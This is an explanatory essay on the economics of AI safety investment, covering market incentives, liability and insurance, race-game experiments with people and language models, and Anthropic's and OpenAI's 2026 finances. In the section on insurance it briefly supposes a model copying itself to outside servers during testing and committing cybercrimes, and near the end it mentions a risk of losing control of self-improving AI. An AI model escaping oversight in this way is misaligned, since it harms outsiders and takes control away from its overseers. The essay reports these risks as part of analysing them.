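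Customers also have trouble checking what they pay for. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three systems for auditing token counts and found that, in the setting most favourable to cheating, a provider could inflate its hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469 percent without detection. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes five ways to lengthen a model's output while leaving it about as useful. Both papers show what a dishonest provider could do, but neither is evidence that a frontier developer does it.

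### What buyers need to know before they pay for safety

A customer who can see that one model makes fewer mistakes will often pay more for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out when customers can be expected to pay more for safety in general. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

For buyers to reward safety, the company has to know how safe its product is, and buyers have to know too, either before release or from the harm it does afterwards. Buyers must also prefer safer products, and either refuse to buy unsafe ones or pay less for them. When these conditions hold, a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good reason to invest in safety, because an accident would damage its reputation and could bring lawsuits or stricter rules.

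Askell and colleagues doubted that AI would meet these conditions well. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex neural network by inspecting it, and even developers may not know how it will behave. An overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if its customers would pay for more. Buyers can learn from accidents, but only if the accidents are small enough. Buyers may also have no reason to care about harm to outsiders.

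Many other industries also reward speed. Drug companies, for example, gain by getting to market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure together make drug companies bear more of the cost when a product fails. On this view, competition erodes safety when that cost falls on others.

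Being first also has to be worth something. An early developer can win customers who find it hard to leave, and can secure scarce staff and hardware. A later one can copy what worked and wait until the regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues accept that the advantages of going later may outweigh those of going first, in which case developers have less to gain from cutting corners. They describe their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

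### Who pays for safety when businesses build on a model

Many of a developer's customers are businesses that build products on its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then add safety training of their own and compete for travellers. If a chatbot causes an accident, its agency bears the cost.

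An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. The agencies as a group gain nothing when business merely moves between them. Each therefore has a stronger reason to reduce accidents than it would if they were trying to maximise their combined profit. In Tsoy's model, the incentive is stronger by a factor of

$$\frac{2 + \gamma(m - 2)}{2 - \gamma}$$

where m is the number of agencies and γ measures how similar their services are, from near 0 for unrelated services to near 1 for almost identical ones. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents that training can prevent, each agency's chatbot ends up with about 1.5 times as much training as would maximise the industry's profit.

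Safety spending can still be too low. In the same example, it is about 3 percent below what would be best for the industry and its customers together, and even that benchmark leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. With more agencies or more similar services, competition can push safety spending above this benchmark.

The provider has weaker incentives because its safety training helps every agency, but it gets back only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it captures half, the effect of its training on each agency's chatbot grows with the square root of the amount it does, and the agencies add training of their own. If the provider charges each agency the cost of serving it plus a lump sum, it does roughly a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. If it charges per token, it does about 18 percent of the profit-maximising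 amount in the example with five agencies. Tsoy calls the lump-sum arrangement a subscription, but unlike the accounting firm's flat fee, it passes the cost of heavy use on to the customer, so this result doesn't show that flat fees make developers safer.

The provider's shortfall doesn't always make the final product less safe. As long as the agencies add their own training, they make up the difference, but this costs more because each agency repeats work the provider could have done once. If they rely entirely on the provider, its spending alone determines how safe the product is, and that spending could be above or below the level that maximises industry profit.

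In this model, when there are several providers and switching between them is costly, competition lowers their fees but doesn't change safety spending. However, no provider in the model gains by releasing early, so the result doesn't show what happens when safety work delays a launch. Tsoy also considers only harms short of catastrophe.

Making the provider liable helps only in some cases. If courts move part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and safety spending doesn't change. Additional liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it mainly makes the product less profitable, which can reduce spending on safety.

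### Errors that customers notice and catastrophes that hit outsiders

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. Buyers have the most influence over small, frequent accidents that affect them directly. They notice when a model invents facts, leaks their data or insults their customers, and they can switch to another developer. Trout points out that a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a substantial advantage over its rivals, so competition encourages work on the problem.

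Customer pressure for safety and reliability depends partly on who pays. A business that pays by the task can test several models and move its spending to the most reliable one. If advertising funds the product, the paying customer is the advertiser, who will probably object to offensive output beside its adverts but may care less whether the answers are correct. Trout's review of economic research found that companies take less care when buyers can't see how safe a product is, and that reputation becomes a weaker incentive as competition increases.

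Preventing a rare catastrophe brings much less commercial benefit. A developer that takes no precautions may look just as safe as a careful one for years, and may have a better product because it spent the money on something else. Some catastrophes would not involve a customer. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

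Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harms that would cost more than the company owns. Consider two hypothetical risks, each with an average cost of $1 billion a year. In the first, a model makes 1,000 errors a year that each cost somebody $1 million. In the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A developer that owns $100 billion and is liable for all the damage can pay for the errors in full, so preventing them is worth up to $1 billion a year to the company. Preventing the catastrophe is worth only $100 million a year to it, because it can lose no more than the $100 billion it owns.

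Ordinary insurance leaves most of this gap open. Trout expects existing policies to cover most of the small accidents AI has caused so far, although insurers have begun to add AI exclusions. Policies cover catastrophes less well because they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim.

Trout nevertheless concludes that inability to pay is not the main problem. Commercial insurers could cover a single company for perhaps $20 billion at most, and the largest technology companies could pay that themselves. In 2025 Trout was less sure about Anthropic and OpenAI, but Anthropic now has far more than $20 billion on hand. For damage on that scale, Trout thinks the race for market share does more than inability to pay to make companies less careful. A young company that must keep growing to satisfy its investors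 is more likely to fail because it falls behind than because it causes a catastrophe, so it spends its money on keeping up. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is a guess, but it fits research Trout cites from other industries, where companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries.

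Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, ideally through one specialist insurer that they own together. Premiums would make developers pay now for a disaster that might happen much later, and the insurer would have no stake in which of them won the race. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concedes that even accurate premiums would not remove the advantage of moving first. The insurer would have to change what developers do, by enforcing safety standards or paying for safety research itself. It would also have to set premiums for disasters that have never happened, and no commercial insurer could cover human extinction.

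## Race games played by people and by language models

A laboratory game can show how people behave in a race, which may differ from the usual assumption in economic models that each rival works out its best response to the others. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up strangers online and had each play a company racing to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Players received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices, their rival's choices and luck.

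### How the game works

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advances a player's company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Players also earn money each round, in units worth 2p. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 unit, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. It lasts nine rounds on average, and nobody knows which round will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 units, and players tied for the lead split it.

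Unsafe moves add to the risk of a setback, in which a company loses everything it earned in the race. Only a company that wins or ties faces this risk. It equals the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Here is an invented race that ends as early as it can, with the maximum at 60 percent:

| Round | A's move | B's move | Units earned (A, B) | Total steps (A, B) |
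|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 1.0, 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.5, 3.0 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 4.0, 4.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1.0, 1.0 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6.0 |

A wins by half a step. It chose Unsafe in three rounds out of five, so its risk of a setback is three fifths of 60 percent, or 36 percent. If it avoids a setback, it keeps 108.4 units, worth £2.17. B keeps its 6.6 units, worth 13p, and its two Unsafe moves carry no penalty because it lost.

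Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61.2 units when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27.2 at 60 percent and 6.8 at 90 percent. Both do better by going fast in the low-risk version, so this is not racing in the strict sense. In the other two versions, both do much worse by going fast.

### What the players responded to

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, developed the model on which the game is based. In a short race for a large prize, they found that Unsafe play takes over unless the maximum risk is above

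$$1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

where s is the speed of Unsafe development relative to Safe. With s at 1.5, the threshold is 78 percent, so players should mostly choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is 60 percent and Safe when it is 90.

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the lower-risk and the higher-risk group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that the higher risk would make people more careful. A separate test of each player's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either.

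Fernández Domingos and Han then added the group with a 10 percent maximum, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The gap is modest, about a third of a standard deviation. Differences between the groups may explain part of it, since South Africans made up 69 percent of the low-risk group but 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the direct effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

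The opponent's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. At that ratio, someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time. The size of this effect is uncertain. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high in one analysis but only 1.3 times as high in another, which accounted for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others overall. The second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

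The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 57 percent of the time when one step behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, and across all situations there was no clear link between position and how often players chose Unsafe.

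These averages could still hide a real effect. People who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead, so leaders look reckless even if being ahead makes a person more careful. A cleaner test would give a randomly chosen player a head start. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for the effects of position and of the opponent's moves only after their original predictions had failed, so both findings need a new experiment to confirm them.

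Every player in the experiment had a rival, and Unsafe moves have a higher payoff in each round, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Measuring this would require a comparison group of players working alone towards a fixed target.

### A population that copies success

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of 100 players with four possible strategies. Two of them are to always choose Safe and to always choose Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. Players from time to time compare their expected earnings with someone else's and may switch. The chance that a player using strategy B adopts strategy A is

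$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_A - f_B)}}$$

where the two f's are the strategies' expected earnings and β is how strongly players respond to the difference. If A earns 10 units more, a player almost certainly switches when β is 2, but does so only 52.5 percent of the time when β is 0.01.

When β is 2, the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10 percent, it is to always choose Unsafe. At 60 percent, it is to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent, it is to open with Safe and then copy the opponent. This last strategy succeeds because, against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, the copier stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it never wins and never faces the setback.

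This version predicts far more extreme behaviour than people showed. The best-fitting version sets β to 0.01 and has players pick a new strategy at random 5 percent of the time. It reproduces the modest drop in Unsafe play between the low-risk group and the other two. But a population split equally among the four strategies would choose Unsafe exactly half the time, so a model with this much randomness was likely to come fairly close to the human figures. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the good fit is not evidence about how people respond to falling behind.

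### Seven language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They tested two small OpenAI models (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three of Google's faster and cheaper Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the Gemini models.

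The models also responded to risk in very different ways. For each maximum risk, the table gives the share of Unsafe moves made by people, by the simulated population with β at 2, and by the five models with a full breakdown. The figures for people start at the second round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |
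| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never when the risk was high. These choices are close to what two companies would choose if they decided jointly, perhaps because Opus 5 was playing against a copy of itself.

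Individual people differed from one another much more than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, while three cautious patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's play. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it behaved differently. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move but was of little use in predicting the model's.

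It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older open-weight model from Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each move, its share of Unsafe moves rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules had not changed.

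### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither language model chose Unsafe steadily more often as rivals were added, although Gan's economic model would predict such an increase under its main assumption about risk.

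However, this is a poor test of that prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies share a fixed benefit of 4 units a round, and each company that chooses Safe loses 1 unit. If they all choose Safe, each makes a net gain of 0.33 units a round with three companies but a net loss of 0.2 with five.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. It chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the pattern reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63 percent of the time and those in last place 50 percent. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because the runs with the most Unsafe moves had already taken the lead. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

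### If companies ask a model for advice

Neither experiment tested how models advise companies, but the models' narrow range of play could be a problem if rival developers ask the same model whether to delay a launch. Two groups of human strategists might disagree, but the model could give both developers the same answer, leading both to hold back or both to hurry.

The wording of the question could also matter a great deal. Pham and colleagues described the executive as having one of six levels of appetite for risk, and going from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that describes itself as bold might therefore get bold advice and mistake it for an independent judgment.

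In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI developers. Language models played the developers' strategy teams, which divided their budgets among research, safety and product work. The researchers use the simulation to suggest hypotheses, not to predict what real companies will do, and they cite evidence that actors simulated this way vary too little.

### A £2 prize and a company's future

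In a game, researchers can hold constant everything that differs between real companies, such as their products, finances and legal advice. They can then test whether position in a race is enough to change how much risk people take. The human experiment gives weak evidence that it is.

The experiment can't show how a board would behave with billions of dollars at stake. The players were anonymous, had no customers or shareholders, and kept their £2 fee even after a setback. A board might be more careful than the players because an accident could bring lawsuits and ruin the company's reputation. It might also take more risks because the company could lose funding if it fell behind.

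The game also leaves out harm to others, since a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. These players therefore had more reason to be careful than real developers do.

### Why a leader might slow down and a follower might not

The players' tendency to copy their opponents fits Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, in which a firm facing a high enough risk wants to stop only if its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

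The link between position and risk most resembles the restrained equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In that equilibrium, the follower always goes at full speed, which adds no danger while it is behind. The leader gets a certain distance ahead of the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

The laboratory game creates a similar incentive. A player half a step behind a rival who chooses Safe can catch up only by choosing Unsafe, and faces no setback if it still loses. The leader can stay ahead of a Safe rival by choosing Safe. The payoffs alone would therefore give the trailing player more reason than the leader to take risks, though Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players feared falling behind.

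The size of the gap should matter too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities, a leader takes fewer risks as its lead grows. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, predicts that a bitter rival will cut corners if it is close enough to have a chance, but hold back if it is far behind. The experiment is a poor test of this second prediction, because a player can lose at most half a step a round and cannot leave the race.

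## Company accounts: usage revenue at Anthropic and subscriptions at OpenAI

A company's accounts can show how much a developer gains by growing quickly and what it owes if growth stops. Researchers using economic models and laboratory games have to assume both. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the US securities regulator a confidential draft of its S-1. It published the document on 26 October, added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reported that the main offering raised about $81 billion at $83 a share.

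OpenAI is still private and probably won't list its shares until 2027, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Outsiders know its finances only from its announcements and from press reports, so they can examine Anthropic's business much more closely.

### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.28 billion. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of that, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers who pay for what they use.

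Subscriptions still matter to Anthropic. Over the first nine months of the year, usage brought in $26.3 billion and subscriptions $6.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Subtracting first-half subscription revenue leaves about $3.7 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined.

Much of the usage revenue comes from a few very large buyers. Fried (2026) reported in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months. They spent an average of about $1.7 billion each, so losing one would cut Anthropic's revenue by around 5 percent. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply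 its computing capacity and sell competing AI products.

Existing customers account for much of the growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent. On the usual definition, this means that customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter growth over the previous year to new models and products that led customers to use Claude more. Usage-based pricing should produce this kind of growth when models improve. Some of the increase probably came from companies giving Claude to more of their staff, which they might have done without a new model.

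Fried also reports that between 5 and 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers. Breaking the terms of service isn't necessarily dangerous, but stricter enforcement would cost Anthropic sales whatever the reason for it.

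### What it costs to serve them

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. This was 135 percent more than a year earlier, while revenue rose by 1,300 percent. Serving customers therefore took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from about 88 cents in the first half of 2025. That left about 85 cents of each dollar, up from about 12, to pay for the cloud providers' share of sales, staff and research.

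Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for research and development at $9.7 billion in the same half-year. That exceeds the $8.95 billion that Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives for all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure. Kahn's figure may be the company's entire research and development expense, including salaries. If Franzen's total is right, research, internal use and free users together cost about $6.5 billion.

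Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months on revenue of $33.2 billion, but $94 billion of the loss was an accounting adjustment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of the adjustment comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When investors value the company more highly, those shares rise in value and the company records a loss, although it spends no cash. For example, if an investor lends $100 through such a note and the shares it will turn into rise in value to $300, the company records a loss of $200. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, which Franzen notes was partly due to the timing of payments.

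### A quarter of slower growth

The operating result leaves out those adjustments, so it better reflects how the business is doing. The table shows it in millions of dollars for each quarter of 2026. The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4,731 | 6,398 | −1,667 |
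| April to June | 11,555 | 10,581 | +974 |
| July to September | 16,956 | 17,523 | −567 |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. The dollar increase also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI released an impressive one, though some people blame the summer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts also reduced the increase by about $600 million.

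Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to two items. One was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other was $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than compute it orders years ahead.

This spending is good evidence that Anthropic places a high value on getting compute quickly. If short-term compute costs 50% more than the same capacity under a long contract, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra in one quarter to have the chips immediately. It could have waited for cheaper capacity and made some customers or researchers wait too. Its choice suggests that it expected waiting to cost more, perhaps because customers would have gone elsewhere. But a monopolist with a long queue of customers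 might also pay extra for chips, so the spending doesn't show how much competition contributed to the hurry.

### Compute for years, customers by the month

Nolan reports that Anthropic expects new dedicated infrastructure to replace its expensive short-term compute. To get a lower price, the company has to commit to payments many years ahead. Some of these long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity.

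Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue it has not yet earned. That is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has tried to persuade more business customers to sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend by offering a lower price per token.

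A fall in demand reduces a developer's profit more when the developer can't cut its spending on compute. For example, a developer might rent compute for $100 million a year and use it to generate $200 million in revenue. If customers halve their use and the developer can return half of the chips, its profit falls from $100 million to $50 million. If it still has to pay for all the chips, its profit falls to zero.

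A developer that lost customers could use the idle chips for research at no extra cost, which might even speed up its research for a while. But the research wouldn't bring in money to pay that month's bill. To bring in revenue quickly, the developer would have to cut prices, find new customers or release something better.

Anthropic likewise told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," to generate the cash for these commitments. It also wrote, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time." Revenue can keep rising quickly while its growth rate falls, but the company has signed contracts on the assumption that it will grow a great deal more.

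### How large are the commitments?

News outlets published very different totals for Anthropic's commitments within about a week, mostly because the October filing left the total blank. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes the words "more than $" followed by an empty space. Readers had to add up individual contracts, and they included different ones.

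| Published total | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Future purchases of cloud computing from major partners, according to Kahn |
| $637 billion | 26 October | "Computing commitments", according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, whom Fried quotes |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | Kahn's cloud purchases plus leases of computing chips |
| About $800 billion | 28 October | Compute commitments, in estimates by Mowshowitz and Parekh |
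| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |

The $750 billion total differs from the $475 billion total only because it includes about $275 billion of chip leases. One equipment lease accounts for $125.2 billion of rent over five years, according to Franzen. Tunguz's figure is between the two totals and may include only some of the leases.

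Anthropic's own total is the most complete, because it includes contracts signed after 30 September and leases that haven't started. Little of the increase came from new business. For example, the commitment to Google's cloud rose by $6.8 billion between the two filings, to $121.3 billion.

EconoTimes reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion total belongs to arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to end, or that depend on conditions not yet met. Without those, the total is $681.6 billion. The SpaceX contract, which could cost Anthropic up to $120.5 billion through 2029, may make up much of the $213.8 billion, since either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that don't state a fixed amount.

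Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, $67.8 billion. Its commitments through the end of 2030 total about $447.5 billion, so payments from October 2027 average about $116 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 70 percent from its current pace to cover those payments, and that would leave nothing to pay staff.

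Growth of 70 percent over several years would be modest for a company that grew 47 percent in a slow quarter. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale and private placement in November added about $107 billion. Together these would cover more than three times the next year's commitments, so Anthropic is in no danger of running out of money in 2027, even if growth slows further. It would be in serious trouble if revenue stopped growing for several years, and Franzen reports a warning that missing some payments could also put it in default on other agreements.

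### OpenAI's subscribers, advertisers and business customers

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, started with consumers. In February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and about 50 million paying consumer subscribers, so roughly one user in eighteen paid. Free users cost money to serve, and subscribers can also be unprofitable if they use the product heavily. In January 2025 Altman said OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it much more than the company had expected.

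Advertising lets companies earn money from people who don't pay. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in the United States, and it began in February with users of the free version and of Go, its cheapest subscription. It promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers and kept them out of the more expensive plans. In March it said the test had reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. OpenAI was then taking in about $2 billion a month, so adverts made up less than 1 percent of its revenue. Anthropic has kept adverts out of Claude.

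In March OpenAI said that business customers provided more than 40 percent of its revenue and would probably provide as much as consumers by the end of the year. That month Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff to focus on coding and business users, and the company decided to close Sora, its video app. OpenAI includes its coding agent, Codex, in ChatGPT subscriptions up to a limit and sells extra use, so heavy Codex users pay partly by usage, much like Anthropic's business customers.

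The two companies are becoming more alike. Anthropic's subscription revenue is growing quickly, while OpenAI is moving towards customers whose spending rises with the amount of work a model can do. If usage-based pricing rewards having the best model first, OpenAI now has more to gain from a lead than it did when most of its revenue came from $20 subscriptions. Since OpenAI moved into coding, the two companies also compete for the same engineers' budgets.

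OpenAI also plans to spend heavily, although its figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's signed total. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company reportedly told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. That target may include compute that OpenAI has not yet contracted for. The company also reportedly told them that in 2025 it had taken in $13.1 billion and used up about $8 billion in cash. Cash use differs from an accounting loss, which can include large charges that involve no payment.

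### Why $65 billion and $40 billion don't compare

Before Anthropic's public filing, the most widely quoted comparison put its annualised revenue at more than $65 billion and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* points out that OpenAI excludes the cloud provider's share from its revenue on certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, while Anthropic includes it.

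Accountants choose between the two methods by asking which company controls the product before the customer gets it and is responsible for delivering it. If the developer does both, it is the "principal" and reports the full price, whereas an "agent" for another seller reports only what it keeps. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on the details of their contracts.

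The difference in method explains only a small part of the gap. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the company's revenue would fall by 6 to 10 percent if it switched to OpenAI's method. That would lower it from $65 billion to between about $58.5 billion and $61 billion, still roughly $19 billion to $21 billion ahead of OpenAI. Since about half of Anthropic's sales go through the cloud marketplaces, the estimate implies that the providers keep between an eighth and a fifth of what those customers pay.

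Annualised, or run-rate, revenue also makes a company look larger than it is after an unusually good month, while a company that is growing quickly may soon exceed its own figure. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about half the figure in the headlines.

### If a rival automates research first

Anthropic also gives investors a reason for moving fast that doesn't depend on next year's costs. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the S-1, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not "close the loop". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses this phrase for a possible future in which AI agents can build and train new models themselves, and warns that this could increase the risk of humans losing control of AI.

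The commitments help explain why coming second could be so costly. If a rival's AI can improve its models much faster than human researchers can, the rival's products may soon be better and cheaper. Anthropic's customers could then switch within weeks, but Anthropic would have to keep paying most of its compute bills for years.

Gan's model assumes that developers are competing for a large prize, and Anthropic's S-1 is fairly direct evidence that at least one of them believes the prize exists. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in the November amendment that it might "imminently" reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that its safety framework singles out.

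### How far to trust a prospectus

In the United States, investors who lose money can sue over a serious risk that the prospectus left out, so lawyers include almost anything that might go wrong in these warnings. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. The risks range from a dispute with the Pentagon to human extinction. A warning about losing to rivals is therefore weaker evidence of what executives expect than the same statement in an internal plan would be.

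Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the S-1 because it wanted to look like a normal company. If he is right, the filing is a poor guide to how the company would act when safety and revenue conflict.

The contracts and financial results deserve more trust than the warnings Anthropic's lawyers wrote, although auditors have not yet checked the third-quarter figures. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of payments due and $67.8 billion of annualised revenue, so it needs to grow. It could do so without cutting safety, by selling its existing models to more companies or by making its agents reliable enough for work that customers won't yet give them.

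Anthropic estimates that safety work used 6 percent of its research compute in one week in July. Even if research compute cost the full $9.7 billion in Kahn's report, that share would come to about $0.6 billion in six months, or $1.2 billion a year. Cutting it entirely would do little to pay for $69.8 billion of commitments, which suggests that the pressure on safety would be strongest somewhere other than its compute budget.

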